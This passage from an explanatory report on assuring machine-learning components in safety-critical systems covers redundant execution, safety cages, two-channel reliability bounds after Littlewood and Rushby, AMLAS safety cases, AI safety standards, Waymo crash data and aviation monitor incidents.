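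The researchers measured a delay of 9 to 18 microseconds between the starts of the two copies, but they assumed that it lasted for the whole calculation. Very short programs finish before the second copy starts, so they run on the microcontroller instead. Programs that fill more than half of the GPU have to be split up so that two copies fit side by side, which made two of the test programs about 2.5 times slower than when the copies ran one after the other. The tests used general computing benchmarks and showed that the copies can run on different units. They introduced no hardware faults, so they did not measure how many errors the comparison catches. The copies still share some parts, including the scheduler that distributes the work.

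In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues introduced faults and ran two copies of a driving program in a simulator, giving the copies alternate sets of sensor data. Successive camera images show nearly the same scene but differ in many of their bits, so a permanent fault is likely to affect the two copies differently. The system raises an alarm if their braking, acceleration or steering commands differ too much. Each copy processes only half of the data, so the pair needs about as much computing power as one ordinary copy, but twice the memory.

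Faults injected into the main processor either had no effect or caused a crash or other error that the computer could detect by itself. GPU faults could change the driving commands without causing a detectable error. Comparing the two copies caught 87% of the dangerous GPU errors (recall), and 87% of the alarms were justified (precision). A method that looked for sudden changes in the output of a single copy had a recall of 52% and a precision of 17%. Comparing the copies raised no alarms in runs without faults. Jha and colleagues left out faulty sensors and wrong answers to unfamiliar images.

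### Comparing answers by meaning

SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project, tried to cover hardware faults and the network's own errors with one method. It aimed to make deep learning comply with functional safety requirements without losing performance, according to *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, a page in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes giving each copy of a network a slightly altered image, for example with a little random noise, and comparing what the answers mean instead of checking them bit by bit. Two detections of a pedestrian can then agree even if their confidence scores differ slightly. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) lets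 engineers run two or three copies of the object detector YOLOv4 this way.

The method should work well against hardware faults because each copy performs different calculations, as with alternate camera images. It is less promising against the network's own errors. When Machida added noise in a digit experiment, the network repeated 85% of its errors, so a second copy would have exposed at most 15% of them, though that figure comes from one small network.

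*Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) describes a check that needs less hardware, in which a smaller processor repeats the network's calculation with less precise numbers and looks for large deviations. The check cannot detect hardware errors whose effect is smaller than the normal difference between the two calculations, and the less precise copy will probably repeat most of the network's wrong answers.

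### Two computers on one robot

If one chip leaves too many shared parts, a team can use two. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a system that slows or stops an industrial robot when a person comes too close. Two matching computers, each with its own memory and power supply, run the detection independently. They exchange regular "heartbeat" signals and measure each other's voltage. The researchers introduced four faults:

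| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Lost heartbeat | 52 ms | 39.6 s |
| Frozen AI processor | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Drop in supply voltage | 38 ms | 39.5 s |
| Camera fault | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

While one computer restarts, the other keeps protecting people, but it has no spare for about 40 seconds. The camera fault takes 2 seconds to detect because the team set a long threshold to ignore brief disturbances. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time, so the other computer must still have a working view of them. The team did not test what happens when both computers miss the same person in the same scene. Huang and colleagues do not claim the system is ready for certification.

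### Causes that remain shared

Even with separate domains or computers, a team has to look for causes that can defeat the network and its protection together:

- Power: a voltage drop can disturb every component on the same supply.
- Clock: if a watchdog uses the same clock as the program it watches, and that clock runs at half speed, a limit of 100 milliseconds becomes 200.
- Camera: dirt or glare can hide a pedestrian from every component that uses the same image.
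- Training data: networks trained on the same labels can learn the same omissions.
- Requirements: if the specification assumes that people always stand upright, a network and a monitor can both meet it and still ignore someone lying on the road.
- Software updates: one faulty update can disable both computers if the team installs it on them at the same time.

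## How can a team show that the whole system is safe enough?

Removing shared causes of failure makes a system safer, but whoever approves it will also want to know how often it is likely to fail. The most direct way to find out is to run the finished system and count failures, but this works only for modest reliability targets.

### How far testing can go

Suppose that a system fails on a random demand with probability p. The chance that it handles n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). After a perfect record of n demands, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the bound is

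p ≈ 3/n.

The same formula works for hours of operation. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous failure from random hardware faults in 100 million hours. To show by testing that a whole system is that reliable, a team would need about 300 million hours without a failure, which would take a thousand cars 34 years of driving day and night. If one failure occurred, the team would need about 470 million hours in total.

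These figures also depend on the test conditions matching real use and on the team noticing every failure. To notice every failure of a pedestrian detector, the team has to know where the pedestrians really were.

Retraining makes the problem worse, because new weights can change the network's answer to any input. If a team released a new network every three months, the same thousand cars would collect about 2.2 million hours on each version. Those hours would support a claim of at most one failure in about 730,000 hours. Hours from earlier versions still provide some evidence if the versions behave alike, but the team has to justify that assumption.

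### A channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) combines a modest test result for one system with evidence that a second, simpler system may have no design faults. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, and its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults at all.

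Littlewood and Rushby call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is "perfect" if no design fault will ever make it fail, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, so they work with the probability p_B that B is imperfect. If A fails on a random demand with probability p_A, then

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, which cannot happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that it fails whenever A does. So the system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.

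A's failure probability can be multiplied by p_B here because p_B is the probability that B's design contains a fault, not the rate at which B fails. Whether the design contains a fault doesn't depend on the next demand, so learning that it contains one doesn't make A any more likely to fail on that demand. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels is wrong because both tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

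Dependence can still enter through the assessors, who do not know the true values of p_A and p_B. If A fails in a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and trust B less as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common cause, such as a shared sensor or a wrong requirement, defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

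where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates when there is no common cause. In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻². The bound is then

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵,

or one failure in 50,000 demands. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 150,000 demands without a failure, while 3,000 are enough to support the claim of 10⁻³ for A. The comparison is rough, because the estimates are averages of the assessors' beliefs and not 95% bounds.

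Once C dominates the bound, improving the channels barely lowers it. If P_A and P_B both fell to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the bound would only fall to about 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby chose 10⁻⁵ for C partly because guidance for UK nuclear plants recommends it as the lowest probability anyone should claim for common causes. They accept that one can read their result as a warning against claims of extreme reliability.

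An alternative calculation uses confidence levels and does not assume that the assessors' beliefs are independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The calculation multiplies the two bounds and adds the doubts of 5% and 10%. The resulting claim is much stronger, but it has a 15% chance of being wrong.

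The estimate of P_B is the weakest part of the argument. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple channel with thorough formal verification, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand...*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the requirement from a perfect channel to a "quasi-perfect" one, which fails too rarely to matter in practice.

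### From two channels to a safety cage

In a safety cage, the network runs the machine all the time and the monitor looks for dangerous behaviour. Littlewood and Rushby therefore replace the failure probability of channel A with a failure rate F. If P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most

M + F × P,

where M is the rate of failures caused by anything the network and the monitor share. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and P is 10⁻³. Without shared parts, at most one dangerous command in 10 million hours would go undetected. If both rely on a LiDAR that fails unnoticed once in a million hours, the limit rises to 1.1 per million hours, and nearly all of it comes from the LiDAR.

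The team needs a second calculation for false alarms, because a monitor could catch every dangerous command by ordering the car to stop all the time. Where false alarms are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of a fault that causes them may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. If tests have already shown that such a fault would rarely cause a false alarm, a probability of about 10⁻³ may be enough.

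Neither formula accounts for what happens after the monitor raises an alarm. Even if the monitor is perfect, the fallback could still drive the car into a lorry.

The argument also makes retraining less of a problem. The team has to measure F again for the new network, but a proof about a conventional monitor remains valid as long as the proof does not depend on the network's weights. The team can then use its test hours to demonstrate a target such as one failure in 10,000 hours, which takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure.

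### Can a learned monitor qualify?

A monitor that compares a battery's temperature with a fixed limit is a good candidate for perfection, because a team can write down its rule in full and prove that the program follows it. A learned monitor has no such rule to check it against. Bensalem and colleagues think a possibly perfect machine learning model is unlikely to exist for any real application, because failures are too easy to find.

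Littlewood and Rushby hold that if final testing reveals even one failure, the team can no longer claim that the channel is perfect and must replace it. SMIRK's autoencoder let 23 false positives through in its independent verification, so its probability of imperfection is 1. The bound then equals the failure rate of the network alone, as if there were no cage.

The autoencoder removed most false positives, so this bound greatly understates its benefit. But to claim that benefit, a team has to treat a learned monitor like a second network and measure how often the two networks fail together. The 3/n limit also applies to that measurement.

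Proving part of a learned monitor correct does not avoid this problem. A team could prove that the car always brakes when the anomaly score exceeds a threshold, but the proof would not cover whether the score rises when the network is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby draw the same distinction for conventional monitors. The monitored property matches the real danger better in some situations than in others, so a team has to measure the match as a reliability.

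This match can matter far more than the proof. Suppose the network again gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, but the monitored property reveals only 90% of these commands. Even with P at 10⁻³, the rate of undetected failures is

10⁻⁴ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour,

about a hundred times the earlier figure of 10⁻⁷.

A sensible design can use both a conventional and a learned monitor. The team bases its numerical safety claim on the conventional monitor alone and treats the learned one as an extra precaution. The team still has to count the learned monitor's false alarms, because they can cause accidents.

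### Dividing the claims in a safety case

A safety case brings together the test results, proofs and judgements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops for stop signs". Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

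AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, covers the part of the case about the machine learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages. The team first determines which of the system's safety requirements apply to the component, then translates them into measurable requirements for the model. The next three stages cover data, training and verification. In the last stage, the team checks that the installed component still meets the system's requirements. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, and the team may return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem.

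Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a detector for stop signs. The team starts from the number of signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver, and divides it by the number of signs the car will pass. Since the camera captures many frames of each sign, the team can then work out how many of those frames the detector has to get right. The example arrives at three requirements:

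- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.
- The probability of reporting a sign that is not there must be below 1% per frame.
- The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

These requirements make sense only together with the software that uses the detections. At 10 frames a second, an error rate of just under 1% would produce a false stop sign about every 10 seconds, so that software must not brake in response to a single frame. If the team counts the frames of all signs together, a detector that misses one sign in twenty completely and finds the rest in every frame would still meet the 95% requirement.

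The second stage turns the requirements into a single target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The model must also meet this target in rain, fog and glare, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Mean average precision also reflects how well the boxes are placed, and a good result for one kind of error can hide a poor result for another. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the team to show that a model that meets the target satisfies all three original requirements.

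AMLAS assumes that the system's engineers have given the component the right requirements. If a cage is to take over part of the work, they have to justify that division elsewhere in the safety case. Suppose the car may miss one stop sign in 100,000, and a conventional program compares its position with a map of known signs. The claims could then be as follows:

- Network: it misses at most one sign in 1,000.
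- Cage: the map check catches at least 99% of the signs the network misses, and it works in time.
- System: the network and the map check share no cause that would make the 99% too optimistic, and the car stops safely when the cage intervenes.

The third claim is the hardest to support. A temporary sign at roadworks may look different from the signs in the training data and be missing from the map. If only 5% of the network's misses involve such signs, the map check catches at most 95% of the misses, and the car misses at least five signs in 100,000. Separate reports on the network and the map would not show this overlap, so the team has to test both on the same signs.

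Someone also has to keep the safety case up to date. Lee and colleagues, who write mainly about generative AI, note that traditional safety cases assume a fixed configuration, but a supplier may update an AI model without the system owner's knowledge. A car maker that buys a perception network needs at least a contractual right to be told when the weights change, so that it can repeat the tests that depend on them.

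### What standards and regulators ask for

Several documents now cover AI in safety-critical systems, but few specify how much safety credit a team may claim for a cage or a second network. Bensalem and colleagues criticized standards and guidelines in 2023 for offering only high-level principles and leaving the concrete methods open to interpretation.

For cars, the main documents are ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO/PAS 8800 to their battery estimator. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but does not prescribe an architecture.

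Two documents apply across industries. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment that AI controls. The second case is the simplest form of safety cage. The planned specification TS 22440 keeps the same distinction. Its first part covers requirements for methods and architectures, among other things, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Those requirements would be a significant step for teams that want a rule to follow, because a technical report only provides information.

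Aviation has the most specific limits. In its 2024 Concept Paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises that some applications may not fully meet its objectives for explaining a model and controlling how the model learns. A developer can cover the remaining risk by monitoring the AI's output and switching to a traditional backup. The developer may have to show that this protection is sufficiently independent of the AI, and cannot use it to make up for gaps in the safety assessment or cybersecurity.

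The paper also restricts where AI may be used. In aviation, software and hardware are graded from A, the strictest level, to E. EASA will initially accept AI components on aircraft only if they contain nothing at level A or B. EASA also rules out lowering the level of any part within an AI component. This appears to prevent a developer from putting two different networks in one component and developing each less rigorously because the other backs it up.

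A conventional monitor outside the AI component may still help. Littlewood and Rushby cite aircraft guidelines that allow a level A system to consist of a level C main channel and a level A monitor. A level C network could in principle be the main channel, but the developer would have to convince the regulator that the monitor detects the network's dangerous errors.

The aviation industry is preparing a joint standard with a similar limit, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, and only up to level C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the responsible committees. For air traffic control, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's paper. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments.

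| Document | Field | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Cars | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Cars | Published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | First published in 2020 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All industries | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | All industries | In development; comments on part 3 closed in April 2026 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Aviation | Published in March 2024 |
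| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 3 | Aviation | Proposed in June 2026; comments closed in August |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Proposed in November 2025 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Aviation | Draft |

Standards from ISO, UL, SAE and EUROCAE are voluntary unless a regulator, a law or a contract requires them, though a court may ask why a manufacturer ignored one. The guidance in EASA's Concept Paper is also non-binding, but it has more influence in practice because EASA decides whether to certify the aircraft.

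Binding rules for aviation are being developed. The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and EASA responded with NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, but EASA (2026) did not include that proposal in the recent work it listed for a September conference. The committees writing the industry standard had aimed for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December, with the next meeting on 7 December.

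A team deciding now can therefore rely on established rules for the conventional parts of its system, including the cage. For the network, most of the guidance is advisory or still in draft, so the team will have to agree with its regulator or assessor on what evidence is sufficient.

### What driverless cars have shown on the road

The largest body of field evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

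That is strong evidence that the whole system avoids ordinary injury crashes well, even though the company did the analysis itself and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. The evidence about deaths is much weaker. The US has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only about three in that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

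The distance is also short by the standards of safety engineering. If the cars averaged 20 miles per hour, they drove for about 13.5 million hours. Even if the software never changed and no dangerous failure occurred, that would support a claim of at most one dangerous failure per 4.5 million hours.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so these events would not appear in a count of injury crashes. A cage that checks only for collisions would not have prevented them, because a closed lane can be empty. To catch this kind of error, the cage needs a rule about where the car may drive and a reliable way to recognise a closure, which may require another neural network.

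Waymo's crash figures come from cars with all their protection switched on, so they cannot show how much cages or redundant components contribute. The clearest way to measure one part's contribution is to remove it and compare the results. Kuutti and colleagues did this with their motorway cage, and Bansal and colleagues with their obstacle check, both in simulators. An operator could do something similar with road data by recording every intervention and replaying the scene without it in a simulator, if the simulator predicts other road users' behaviour well enough. No operator appears to have published such an analysis.

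Accident investigations can isolate the effect of a monitor in a single case. Littlewood and Rushby discuss two aviation cases, neither of which involved a neural network. In one, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly and rolled violently in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The readings were correct, but the monitor, working exactly as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. A cage that rejects unfamiliar inputs could do the same kind of harm, since inputs are likely to look most unusual in an emergency.

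In the other case, two engines on an Airbus A340 lost power during a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. The tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer controlling fuel transfer was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. The backup computer had not taken over because the system wrongly rated the faulty computer as the healthier of the two.

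A separate monitor measured the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The investigators recommended letting the monitor trigger a low-fuel warning regardless of the fuel computers' state. Littlewood and Rushby instead suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.
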